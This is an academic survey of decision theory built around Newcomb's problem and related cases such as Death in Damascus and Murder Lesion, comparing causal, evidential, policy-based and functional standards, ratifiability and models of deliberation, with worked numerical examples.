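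This tie depends on how the forecaster responds to randomising. If it left the box empty for anyone who randomised, the two outright choices would still earn 5.5 each, but every mixed choice would earn less than 1.

The causal standard has no such threshold. Its values for the two choices differ by *K* whatever *q* is, and neither includes *R*. It therefore favours taking both boxes just as strongly when the forecaster is right 99% of the time as when the forecaster guesses.

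### When a standard gives a ranking

The evidential ranking does not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to take each option, provided that her inclinations give her no further evidence about the forecast. Suppose the forecaster is right 90% of the time and she gives probability *c* to taking one box. The probability that she takes one box *and* the forecaster predicted it is 0.9*c*. Dividing by *c* gives the probability that the forecaster predicted one box given that she takes one box, which is 0.9 for any *c* above zero.

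The division is impossible if *c* is 0. If an agent is certain that she won't take one box, then on the usual definition she has no probabilities conditional on taking it, and the evidential standard can't rank that option. Isaac Levi objected more generally, according to the encyclopedia, that people who are deliberating do not have degrees of belief about what they will choose. James Joyce replied that they can, even if we cannot measure these beliefs in the usual way, by offering bets. A bet on your own act might give you a reason to do it, and so change the belief it was meant to measure.

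On the causal standard, the agent's expectations about her own choice can change the value of each option because they affect how likely she thinks each forecast is. In Newcomb's problem with 90% accuracy, an agent who gives probability 0.1 to one-boxing should think the opaque box is full with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Taking one box is then worth $180,000 and taking both is worth $181,000. If she gives one-boxing a probability of 0.9, the values are $820,000 and $821,000, so taking both still ranks higher.

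In Death in Damascus, the causal ranking depends on where the man expects to be, but the evidential ranking does not. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a version in which he values his life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death predicts perfectly. The evidential standard ranks staying in Damascus first whatever he expects to do, because he dies whichever city he chooses and staying saves him a dollar.

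To apply the policy standard, we need to know how Death responds to every policy, including policies the man would never adopt. In this version, if Death foresees even the result of a coin toss, the man's best policy is to stay and save the dollar. If Death foresees only the man's probabilities and matches them, the best policy is to flee with probability 0.49975, a policy worth about $499.50.

### How the best policy can include the worse option

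*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn by trial and error when their payoffs depend on their policies as well as their acts. The paper defines a payoff for every option under every policy, even options the policy never takes. This avoids the evidential standard's difficulty with options of zero probability.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the large prize is 10 and the small one is 5, and the forecaster fills the opaque box with the same probability *p* that the agent takes one box. Taking one box then pays 10*p* on average, and taking both pays 10*p* + 5. To find what the policy earns, we weight these payoffs by how often the agent makes each choice:

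*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average payoff from one box | Average payoff from both | Average payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. But the last column rises as the agent takes one box more often, and is highest when she always does. If she raises *p* by 0.1, she gains 1 because the opaque box is full more often, and loses 0.5 because she takes the small prize less often. Always taking one box is therefore the best policy, but it is not ratifiable, because taking both boxes would pay more under that policy.

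The causal standard compares options while holding the forecaster's response fixed, and the policy standard compares policies while letting the response change. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is about which one should guide an agent who is about to choose, and calculation cannot settle that.

Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem the forecaster predicts the act with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. They consider their own version more realistic for computer programs. Someone with a program's source code might know how often it will take each option without knowing what it will do on a particular occasion.

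### The dominance argument and the riches of one-boxers

The main argument for taking both boxes is that it pays $1,000 more whatever the forecaster predicted. But arguments of this form are not always sound. A student might reason that studying for an exam is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail. That would be a bad reason not to study, because studying makes her more likely to pass. Comparing options separately under each possibility is reliable only if the choice does not affect which possibility is true.

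The two sides disagree about what "makes no difference" should mean. Defenders of the causal standard require only that the choice not influence the forecast. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, so they accept the argument. Defenders of the evidential standard also require that the choice not be evidence about the forecast, a condition Newcomb's problem is designed to violate.

John Pollock, whom Neal discusses, tried to support the dominance argument with a case in which the forecaster bases its predictions on which variant of a gene people have, and the agent can take a free test to find out hers. Once she has the result, she knows whether the box is full, and Pollock thinks everyone would agree that she should take both boxes. Since she would take both whatever the result, he argues, she should take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes her problem. Her choice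 is evidence about the box's contents only before she has the result, so it may be rational to choose differently afterwards. This reply is consistent, but it requires defenders of one-boxing to accept that an agent without the test should take one box, even though she knows she would take both after either result.

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that two-boxers would end up richer if their choice were the rational one, but one-boxers do. With a forecaster who is right nine times in ten, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000.

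Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational choices. One-boxers are richer because most of them found the opaque box full, and each of them would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes. On this view, we should compare people whose boxes had the same contents.

Neal supports this answer with a variant he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. The forecaster samples a population instead of examining individuals, works out whether most people in it take one box, and then fills the box for everyone or for no one. Participants know that 80% of the population makes the same choice, but not which choice. An agent who considers herself typical should therefore think that her own choice is 80% likely to be the popular one, so the evidential standard favours taking one box, as in the original problem. But two-boxers in any population always leave with $1,000 more than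 one-boxers, so the argument from riches no longer seems to apply.

The higher average for one-boxers returns if we combine populations. Take two populations of 100 people, one with 80 one-boxers and one with 20. Everyone in the first finds the million, and nobody in the second does. Across both populations, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000, even though two-boxers are richer within each. Neal's variant therefore shows that a higher average for one-boxers need not mean that anyone became richer *by* taking one box. It does not refute the view that the higher average is reason enough to take one box.

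Another reply accepts part of the argument from riches. According to the encyclopedia, a causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the forecaster, because the disposition influences the forecast. She can still hold that taking one box is irrational once the forecast exists. The causal and policy standards therefore both favour becoming a one-boxer when an agent can prepare. They still differ on what someone should do if she first considers the problem after the forecaster has filled the boxes, and on whether someone who has prepared should then take only one box.

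Some philosophers have tried to show that even the evidential standard favours taking both boxes. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the forecast. If she knows what she believes and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the agent can feel the cause of her choice. Paul Horwich objected that she may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they will lead to a choice, in which case her choice is still evidence about the forecast. Neal adds that Eells's argument works only if all participants are perfectly rational, whereas a proper Newcomb problem needs people who reason in different ways. The defence therefore works for some agents but does not make the two standards equivalent.

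### Functional decision theory

Soares and Levinstein reject both the causal and the evidential standard. They argue against the evidential standard with a blackmail case. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate forecaster knows whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or she has termites and will not pay.

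If she receives the letter, paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites. The evidential standard favours paying because it compares losing $1,000 if she pays with losing $1,000,000 if she refuses. But paying doesn't change whether she has termites, and the policy standard favours refusing. If the chance of termites is 1%, someone who would refuse loses $10,000 on average. Someone who would pay loses the same $10,000 plus another $990 on average, because she gets the letter and pays $1,000 whenever her house has no termites.

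Their alternative, functional decision theory, ranks acts by what would happen if the agent's decision procedure produced them. Its formula resembles the causal one:

*F*(*a*) = Σ P(*f* | do(output = *a*)) × *u*(*a*, *f*).

The "do" means that we imagine setting the procedure's output to *a* and work out what would change. If the forecaster runs the same procedure to make its prediction, the prediction changes along with the act. The link is mathematical rather than causal, just as two calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. In Newcomb's problem, this makes taking one box better. In the blackmail case, changing the output would change the cases in which the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so the agent should refuse to pay.

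Soares and Levinstein's main case against the causal standard adds Mount Olympus to the man's choices in Death in Damascus. In either city, escaping Death is worth $1,000 and dying is worth nothing. On Olympus, escaping is worth −$1 after the cost of the climb, but dying is worth $500, because he gets to talk to the gods. Both cities are worth more than Olympus whatever Death predicted, so the causal standard rules out the climb. But Death will find him wherever he goes, so Soares and Levinstein conclude that he should climb and take the $500. A causal decision theorist can answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that a man who climbs would have received $1,000 by going to either city. The case makes that answer look worse, but it adds no new argument against it.

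Soares and Levinstein acknowledge a more serious gap. A procedure that outputs "one box" could not have output anything else from the same input, so asking what would follow from a different output means reasoning about a mathematical impossibility. They say that no full theory explains how to do this, or how similar two procedures must be for their outputs to change together.

The second gap affects Newcomb's problem directly. Soares and Levinstein assume a forecaster who is right 99% of the time, and infer that its procedure must be highly correlated with the agent's. But in Neal's example with two categories, a forecaster can predict 77% of people correctly by sorting them into groups, without reproducing anybody's reasoning. That accuracy is well above the evidential threshold, yet it isn't clear that the forecast would change if one agent's procedure had a different output. Applying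 functional decision theory therefore requires knowing how the forecaster works as well as how often it is right.

### Forecasts made by simulating the agent

Neal argues that to be right about 99.99% of participants, a forecaster would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail, along with the room around her, because some people's choices depend on whether a certain memory comes back to them or a pencil breaks while they are calculating.

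He assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation would be conscious. An agent who knows about it then can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one, and Neal gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. He also assumes that she wants the real participant to do well, whichever of the two she is. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is simulated, it causes the forecaster to put $1,000,000 in the real box. On the causal standard, the advantage of one box is therefore

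0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The evidential standard also favours one box, by $999,000 × *R*. The causal standard favours one box whenever the agent's probability of being simulated is above 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1%. The threshold is almost the same in Weber's model, where the agent suspects that the forecaster can still change the contents of the box, because in both cases her choice might influence whether the box is full.

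The conclusion depends on assumptions that readers may reject. If simulations are not conscious, the agent knows that she is real, and Neal thinks she should take both boxes. If a simulated agent would not care about the real one, the standards disagree as usual. Neal also doubts that anyone could simulate every participant well enough, since small errors in measuring a brain could change the choice. He accepts that some people will not count this as Newcomb's problem, because the agent is no longer sure that the forecaster has already filled the boxes. Defenders of the causal standard can use his argument to explain why one-boxing seems so attractive when the forecaster is nearly perfect, but the argument doesn't show that their standard favours one box when the agent is certain that she is not a simulation.

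If the simulations are unreliable, the forecaster might run several and follow the majority. Neal works out the case of three, in which the real participant and each simulation independently take one box with probability *p*. The forecaster fills the box if at least two simulations take one box, which happens with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The expected payoff peaks at $1,000,000.08, when *p* ≈ 0.99983. Randomising helps because a single simulation that takes both boxes does not change the majority, while the real participant gets the extra $1,000 whenever she takes both.

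A gain of eight cents is trivial, but the gain grows with the relative size of the small prize. With prizes of 10 and 5, the best policy is to take one box about 91% of the time, which earns about 10.22, compared with 10 for always taking one box. Neal also shows that the agent would herself judge the mixed choice to be right. She has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations, and at the best value of *p*, taking one box and taking both are equally good by both the causal and the evidential standard. Neal assumes that she expects her other versions to randomise with the same probability as she does.

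### Measuring how well a decision theory performs

Sjölander complains that philosophers often claim one decision theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. He proposes judging theories from the position of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, for example through education. A theory's score is the average payoff people would receive if everyone followed it.

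In Newcomb's problem, a population that follows the causal standard takes both boxes, and one that follows the evidential standard takes one, provided that the forecaster is accurate enough. Let *Δ* be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if the policy-maker made everyone follow the causal standard instead of the evidential one. Each person would gain *K* from the transparent box and lose *Δ* × *M* on average from the opaque one. The causal standard therefore scores higher if

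*Δ* < *K*/*M*.

With the usual prizes, the evidential standard scores higher if *Δ* is more than a tenth of a percentage point. If *Δ* were 5 percentage points and everyone switched to the causal standard, each person would gain $1,000 but lose an average of $50,000.

We can write the evidential threshold similarly as 2*R* − 1 > *K*/*M*. The left side is the difference between how often the forecaster predicts two-boxing for people who take both boxes and for people who take one. Sjölander's measure compares the same ratio of prizes with an effect instead of a correlation, and the two can be very different. A forecaster who relies on age, sex and education may be quite accurate in the existing population, but if a course in decision theory changed how people choose, the forecasts would stay the same, so *Δ* would be zero and the causal standard would score higher. If the forecaster relies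 on eye movements or brain activity that reflect how people reason, *Δ* could be close to 1, and the evidential standard would score higher.

Sjölander also introduces personal decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent expects to be best for her in particular rather than on average in her population. He proves that no theory scores higher if agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends. But the second condition fails in Newcomb's problem whenever the forecaster responds to the theory itself. Like the causal standard, personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and the two theories get the same score if the forecaster treats their followers alike.

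A theory that recommends randomising can outperform all of these. If it does, the best probability of two-boxing is one at which a small increase raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by *K*/*M* times that increase. For example, the best policy against Neal's forecaster with three simulations meets this condition.

Under this measure, part of the dispute becomes a factual question about how the forecaster would respond if people reasoned differently. But a causal decision theorist could accept every score and still recommend taking both boxes. She could agree that a policy-maker should teach everyone to take one box, and that it is rational to cultivate that disposition, but deny that this determines what an individual should do once the forecast exists.

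## Testing whether an option still looks best once chosen

On the causal standard, an option can rank first while the agent is undecided but stop ranking first once she chooses it. To test whether an option is ratifiable, we suppose that she has chosen it for good, update the probabilities of the forecasts on that supposition, and recalculate every option's causal value. The option is ratifiable if no other option then has a higher causal value.

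Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the condition as *U*(*A* ‖ *A*) ≥ *U*(*B* ‖ *A*) for every alternative *B*. Here *U*(*B* ‖ *A*) is the value the agent expects to give *B* once she has irrevocably decided on *A*.

### The test in the two standard cases

In Newcomb's problem with a forecaster who is right nine times in ten, the test gives these values.

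| Supposed choice | Chance that the box is full | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Taking both boxes passes the test because it is still $1,000 ahead in the second row, while taking one box fails because it is $1,000 behind in the first.

For Death in Damascus, Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) assigns 10 to surviving and 0 to dying, and subtracts 1 for fleeing to Aleppo. Suppose Death is right 99% of the time.

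| Supposed choice | Chance that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Neither city passes the test. But if the two cities are equally attractive and the man can toss a fair coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee, letting the coin decide does pass, as William Harper argued in 1986.

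More than one option can pass this test. Suppose a forecaster puts $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to take. Once she settles on either box, she should think the money is probably in it. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow calls such decisions self-reinforcing, and decisions like Death in Damascus self-frustrating.

Passing the test doesn't make an option good, either. Brian Skyrms pointed this out in 1984, and Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* illustrates it with a black box and a white box. If the forecaster predicted black, the white box holds $1,000,000 and the black one $2. If it predicted white, the black box holds $1,000 and the white one $1. The agent may also open neither box and receive one cent, and if the forecaster predicted that, both boxes are empty. Each box fails the test, because settling on one makes the other look better. Opening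 neither passes, because an agent who has settled on it should think the boxes are empty and a cent is the most she can get. But she could be sure of at least a dollar by opening either box.

### A case without a forecaster

In 2007 Andy Egan published several cases he considered counterexamples to the causal standard. In one, Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. She would like him dead, but he punishes anyone who shoots and misses. She knows a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim. The lesion has the same role as a forecast would, since Mary's choice is evidence about whether she has it but has no effect on it.

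In Joyce's numerical version of the case, 30% of Mary's population have the lesion. 70% of the people with the lesion shoot and always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot and always hit. Among 100 people, 21 of the 30 with the lesion shoot, as do 7 of the 70 without it. The probability of having the lesion is therefore 21/28, or 0.75, given shooting and 9/72, or 0.125, given refraining. Hitting is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0, so the value of shooting is 10 − 20 × P(lesion).

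| What Mary supposes | P(lesion) | Value of shooting | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her choice yet | 0.30 | 4 | 0 |
| That she shoots | 0.75 | −5 | 0 |
| That she refrains | 0.125 | 7.5 | 0 |

Shooting looks best before she considers what she will do. It no longer looks best once she decides to shoot, because that decision is evidence that she has the lesion and will miss. Refraining doesn't look best once chosen either, because deciding to refrain is evidence that she would have hit.

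### Deliberating until nothing looks better

In Skyrms's account of deliberation, an agent in this position becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose whichever option currently looks better. She then adjusts the probabilities of whatever her choice is evidence about, recalculates, and stops when neither option looks better than the other.

If Mary's confidence that she will shoot is *s*, and the probability of the lesion given each act stays fixed, then

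P(lesion) = 0.75*s* + 0.125(1 − *s*) = 0.125 + 0.625*s*.

The value of shooting is therefore 7.5 − 12.5*s*, which is zero when *s* = 0.6. The lesion then has a probability of 0.5, and shooting and refraining are equally good.

Skyrms's account doesn't specify how fast her confidence that she will shoot changes. Suppose it starts at 28%, the share of people in her population who shoot, and rises by 0.02 for each point by which shooting is ahead.

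| Step | Confidence in shooting | P(lesion) | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.42 | 1.69 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |

Each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.6. If she reacted eight times as strongly, she would jump from 0.28 to 0.92, find that shooting was now worth −4, and jump back to 0.28, repeating this forever. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that adjusting in discrete steps can cause such oscillation. He says that in problems like Death in Damascus, the process is sure to settle if the agent adjusts continuously, or if her reactions weaken suitably over time.

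In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always looks better than taking only the opaque one, so the agent becomes increasingly confident that she will take both and that the opaque box is empty.

Mary's resting point depends on which of her beliefs she holds fixed. Joyce calls the calculation above "free" updating. When her confidence that she will shoot reaches 0.6, she has to believe that 90% of people like her with the lesion and 30% of those without it would shoot. In effect, she concludes that she is more inclined to shoot than other people whether or not she has the lesion. In "constrained" updating, she keeps the original 70% and 10%, and her confidence comes to rest at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. Joyce leans towards the constrained version for this case but admits that he has no principled argument against the other. The options tie at rest in both versions, since the lesion has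 a probability of 0.5 in each.

Joyce interprets Mary's confidence of 0.6 that she will shoot as a measure of how strongly she leans towards shooting once she has used all her evidence. It does not mean that she should shoot with probability 0.6. Because the options tie, she can rationally take either.

Some philosophers object that this leaves the agent without a decision. Schwarz thinks indecision is the right result in his example with a black box and a white box. An agent who is about to open the black box for $2 is almost certain that the white one holds $1,000,000, and an agent who is about to open the white box expects to find more in the black one.

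Schwarz is less sure about the deliberation process itself. It isn't obvious why learning that an option looks better should make an agent only slightly more confident of taking it. She may also end up in a poor state if she starts in the wrong place. When Schwarz lets her open neither box and collect a cent, an agent who starts out almost certain that she will open neither becomes completely certain of it. The danger is remote in this example, because if the forecaster is never wrong, the white box is worth more than a cent whenever the chance that she will open the black one is over 1 in 100 million. But Schwarz notes that it is easy to construct problems in which an agent who starts out indifferent between all her options ends deliberation in a worse state than she could have reached.

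### Whether instability refutes the causal standard

Egan thinks Mary should refrain, and that the causal standard is wrong because it favours shooting. He considers it irrational to take the option that you "confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". Most people who shoot have the lesion, so if Mary shoots, she should expect to miss.

Joyce denies both that the causal standard requires Mary to shoot and that refraining is the only rational choice. On his view, Mary should use the standard to evaluate her options at each moment, but she need not act on every evaluation. Before acting, she should take account of all the relevant evidence she can get without giving anything up, including evidence about what she is inclined to do. She should also be able to believe that she will probably do what her evaluation favours. Her initial preference for shooting meets neither condition, because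 it is evidence that she will shoot, which she has not yet used, and it depends on her thinking that she probably won't. Both conditions hold only at the resting point, where she may either shoot or refrain.

Armendt thinks the causal standard needs no such supplement, because it ranks Mary's options correctly by her beliefs at each moment, and the ranking changes when her beliefs do. He argues that Egan takes the ranking from before Mary considered her own inclination and applies it after she has concluded that she probably has the lesion. By then, the causal standard ranks refraining above shooting. Armendt also suspects that Egan's intuition comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. After another step, Mary would see that a person who refrains probably lacks the lesion, and shooting would look better again.

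Joyce and Armendt differ about an agent who stops deliberating early. If Mary has to act while shooting still looks better, Armendt would say she should shoot. Joyce's conditions are meant for an agent who loses nothing by deliberating, and he can accept that someone should act sooner if further thought would leave them worse off. The practical difference is therefore small. Both views fit Armendt's advice that an agent who recognises that deliberation would end in a tie can skip the calculation and "just pick".

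These replies answer the charge that the causal standard *requires* Mary to shoot, but they still permit her to, which isn't what Egan wanted. The remaining disagreement is easier to see in another of his cases, Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025), a world without psychopaths is worth 100 to Paul, dying is worth −1,000, and not pressing is worth 0. The probability that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he doesn't.

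Pressing and not pressing are equally good when Paul thinks there is a 1/11 chance that he is a psychopath, which happens when he is about 5% confident that he will press. At that point, he may pick either option. But given that he presses, his expected payoff is 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 100 = −890. Many people find it hard to believe that pressing could be rational for him, however unlikely he was to press.

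A causal decision theorist can answer that the −890 reflects what pressing would reveal about Paul, not what it would cause. Causal theorists give the same answer when one-boxers leave with more money. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute the causal standard, Egan's cases don't either. Psychopath Button may make the answer harder to accept, but someone who accepts it for Newcomb's problem needs a further reason to reject it here.

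### A safe third option

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells add a safe option to an unstable decision. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable forecaster called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes.

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

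Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope, but it never ranks first on the causal standard. The boxes contain $100 between them whatever the forecast was, so their causal values always add up to $100, and at least one box is worth $50 or more, which is more than the envelope. Deliberation doesn't help, because it lowers her confidence that she will take the envelope until it reaches zero.

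If the forecaster is right 90% of the time and divides its errors evenly, someone who takes a box gets 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50 on average. An agent who has finished deliberating will value each box at $50, while knowing that people who take a box average $7.50 and people who take the envelope always get $40.

Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing, but they reject the dominance principle behind the usual argument for it and offer a different argument. In a later paper, *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems to show how hard it is to justify taking both boxes in one and the envelope in the other.

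Solomon suggests that the envelope appeals to us because it is safe, and that we can explain its appeal without giving up the causal standard. He uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-averse choice. To value an option, we start with its worst payoff and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. If the weight is the probability itself, the result is expected value. The risk-averse agent in Solomon's example uses the square of the probability as the weight.

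Suppose this agent thinks the forecaster predicted the envelope with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.25. Box A then holds at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25. Its risk-weighted value is $50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25² = $31.25, less than the $40 in the envelope. If she keeps deliberating, she ends up about 85% confident that she will take the envelope, and at that point all three options are equally good.

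Solomon thinks that causal theorists who consider risk aversion rational can therefore accept the envelope, while those who don't can dismiss its appeal as another instance of a familiar mistake.

But even for this agent, the envelope is not ratifiable. Once she has settled on it, she should be 90% confident that the forecaster predicted it, so box A is worth $50 × 0.95² + $50 × 0.05² = $45.25. Solomon accepts that risk aversion makes the envelope a permissible choice but not the only rational one. In his view, anyone who argues that it is the only rational choice must be relying on the low average winnings of people who take a box, a kind of evidence that causal theorists have already set aside.

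A case from Spencer (2021) challenges this reply more strongly. An agent can enter one room and receive $35, or enter another and face the Frustrater. The second room contains boxes and an envelope with a guaranteed $40. A causal agent who isn't risk-averse expects that once inside she would take a box and get $7.50 on average, so she prefers the $35. Solomon replies that a risk-averse agent would take the envelope and can therefore enter the second room.

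This works if she can count on herself to take the envelope. If she expects to reach the resting point and take it only 85% of the time, she has about an 87% chance of getting at least $40. With Solomon's weights, the second room is then worth only about $30, so she should still choose the $35. Showing that taking the envelope is permissible is therefore not enough to support the reply.

Solomon also describes a problem from Arif Ahmed in which risk aversion makes no difference. The man in Damascus can choose between the two cities by tossing a coin whose result Death cannot predict. Ahmed thinks it obvious that he should, but once the man has finished deliberating, tossing the coin and going to either city all give him the same chance of survival. Solomon takes this to confirm that he has identified what is special about the envelope, since none of the man's options is safe.

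### What a stable theory has to give up

Instability troubles some philosophers even when they have no firm view about a particular case. Gallow objects to theories that permit an option but forbid it as soon as the agent chooses it. He calls a theory stable if it can rank all the options using only the payoff of each option in each state of the world and the probability of each state given each option. The agent's confidence about what she will do then makes no difference to the ranking. The evidential standard is stable in this sense, unlike the causal standard.

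Gallow proves that a stable theory has to violate a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. The principle concerns an event that the agent's choice does not influence. If two options are equally rational supposing the event does not happen, she may compare them by supposing that it will. For example, if someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight, nobody can collect if it does, so you can decide whether to accept by supposing that it won't.

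The proof assumes that an option is irrational if it always pays less than some amount and every other option always pays more than that amount. It also assumes that a risk-neutral agent treats an expected sum like a known one. For such an agent, a stable theory must rank the options only by their expected values given each choice she might make.

Gallow's proof is general, but two small decisions show how it works. In both, a forecaster who is never wrong predicts which of two boxes, A or B, the agent will leave behind. The forecaster puts a dollar in that box, with one exception.

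- In the first decision, there is a 10% chance, whatever she chooses, that a machine has put the dollar in A regardless of the forecast.
- In the second, there is a 20% chance given that she takes A, and no chance given that she takes B, that each box holds 50 cents instead.

In the first decision, A is better if the machine has acted. If it hasn't, nothing in the problem distinguishes the boxes, so they tie. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is better overall. In the second decision, the boxes hold the same amount if the exception applies, so she can ignore that possibility. If it doesn't apply, the boxes tie, so by the same principle they tie overall.

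But the expected values are the same in both decisions.

| | Given that she takes A | Given that she takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | $0.10 | $1 |
| Value of B | $0.90 | $0 |

A stable theory must therefore rank the boxes the same way in both decisions, but the principle requires it to prefer A in one and be indifferent in the other.

The evidential standard ranks A above B in both decisions, with A worth 10 cents and B worth nothing. In the second decision, A ranks higher only because taking it is evidence that the boxes hold 50 cents each, and she cannot influence what they hold. The causal standard avoids the contradiction because its ranking depends on how confident she is that she will take A. In both decisions, it ranks A higher if her confidence is below 5/9 and B higher if it is above 5/9.

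Gallow proves a similar result for a weaker principle, which applies only if the two options have the same outcome whenever the event does not happen. This version also assumes that an agent can ignore an option that is certain to be worse than all the others. The causal standard violates that assumption. Suppose door P is sure to pay $100 and door X is sure to cost $100. Door Q pays nothing unless an infallible forecaster predicted X, in which case it pays $101. An agent who is nearly certain that she will choose X should rank Q above P, but if we remove X, she should rank P above Q.

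The theorem does not settle whether the evidential or the causal standard is correct. Evidential theorists already reject the dominance argument for two-boxing, which depends on reasoning similar to the Sure Thing Principle, so rejecting that principle too would change their view little. The theorem is a bigger problem for philosophers who want to keep most of the causal standard but remove its instability. One such proposal calls an option rational if the agent gives it a positive probability at some resting point of deliberation. This proposal is stable, but Gallow shows that it violates the Sure Thing Principle.

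### Deliberation on the evidential standard

Simon Huttegger models deliberation by agents who follow the evidential standard. His model develops Eells's tickle defence by letting the agent learn her own beliefs and desires gradually. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will take the option with the higher evidential value. At the same time, the probability she gives to a forecast if she takes one option moves closer to the probability she gives it if she takes the other, and deliberation ends only when the two are equal.

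In Newcomb's problem, the evidential standard favours taking one box only while doing so raises the chance of the million by more than *K*/*M*. In Huttegger's model this difference in chance shrinks to zero, so two-boxing eventually becomes better and stays better, and the agent ends up taking both boxes wherever she starts.

Khan shows that the model does not lead to the same agreement in Death in Damascus. Let *a* be the chance that Death is in Aleppo given that the man stays, and *b* the chance given that he flees. With Khan's payoffs, staying is worth 10*a* and fleeing is worth 9 − 10*b*, so staying is better if *a* + *b* > 0.9. If the two probabilities move towards each other by equal amounts, their sum stays the same, so the man's initial estimates determine what he does. Starting from 0.01 and 0.99, he becomes certain that he will stay. If he thought Death less reliable at predicting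 people who flee and started from 0.01 and 0.79, he would become certain that he will flee.

A causal agent who deliberates in Skyrms's way reaches neither result. His deliberation settles when he gives Death a 45% chance of being in Aleppo. Khan reports that the agent's confidence in fleeing is then 0.474, but keeping the 99% accuracy fixed, as in the free version of Mary's calculation, gives about 0.449. The evidential agent could reach the same state only if the two probabilities moved unequally and at exactly the right speed, or if he started with the right confidence and with probabilities that add up to 0.9. Khan concludes that the model has not reconciled the two standards for unstable decisions.

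The example that starts from 0.01 and 0.99 also raises a doubt about the model's main assumption. The man ends up certain that he will stay, yet he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, even though Death is right 99% of the time. Huttegger accepts that deliberation may not remove all of the correlation if the agent thinks the forecaster knows more than she does about how she decides. A proper Newcomb problem was meant to satisfy that condition, since nothing the agent learns while deliberating should change how accurate she thinks the forecast is.

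## When mixed choices guarantee a best option

A policy is ratifiable if every option it might select has the highest causal value for an agent who is sure she is following it. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, but letting a fair coin decide is, as long as Death can't foresee how the coin lands. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a forecaster knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of her randomising, and the forecaster's response is continuous, then at least one policy has the highest expected value and at least one policy is ratifiable.

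A response is continuous if a slight change in the policy changes the probability of each forecast only slightly. A forecaster that fills the opaque box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not doesn't respond continuously, because the chance of a full box jumps from 0 to 1 as the probability of one-boxing passes 0.5. Bell and colleagues think many realistic forecasters do respond continuously. Even with a program's source code, a forecaster may not be able to work out exactly how often the program takes each option, but it can estimate this by running the program repeatedly. Suppose it runs the program five times and fills the box if the program takes one box at least three times. Raising the program's probability of one-boxing from 0.5 to 0.51 then raises the chance of a full box only from 0.5 to about 0.519.

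### Why a best policy exists

With two options, a policy is a number from 0 to 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners are the outright choices. In both cases the set of policies is bounded and closed, meaning it includes its edges. If the forecaster's response is continuous, so is the expected value of the policy, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set always reaches a maximum.

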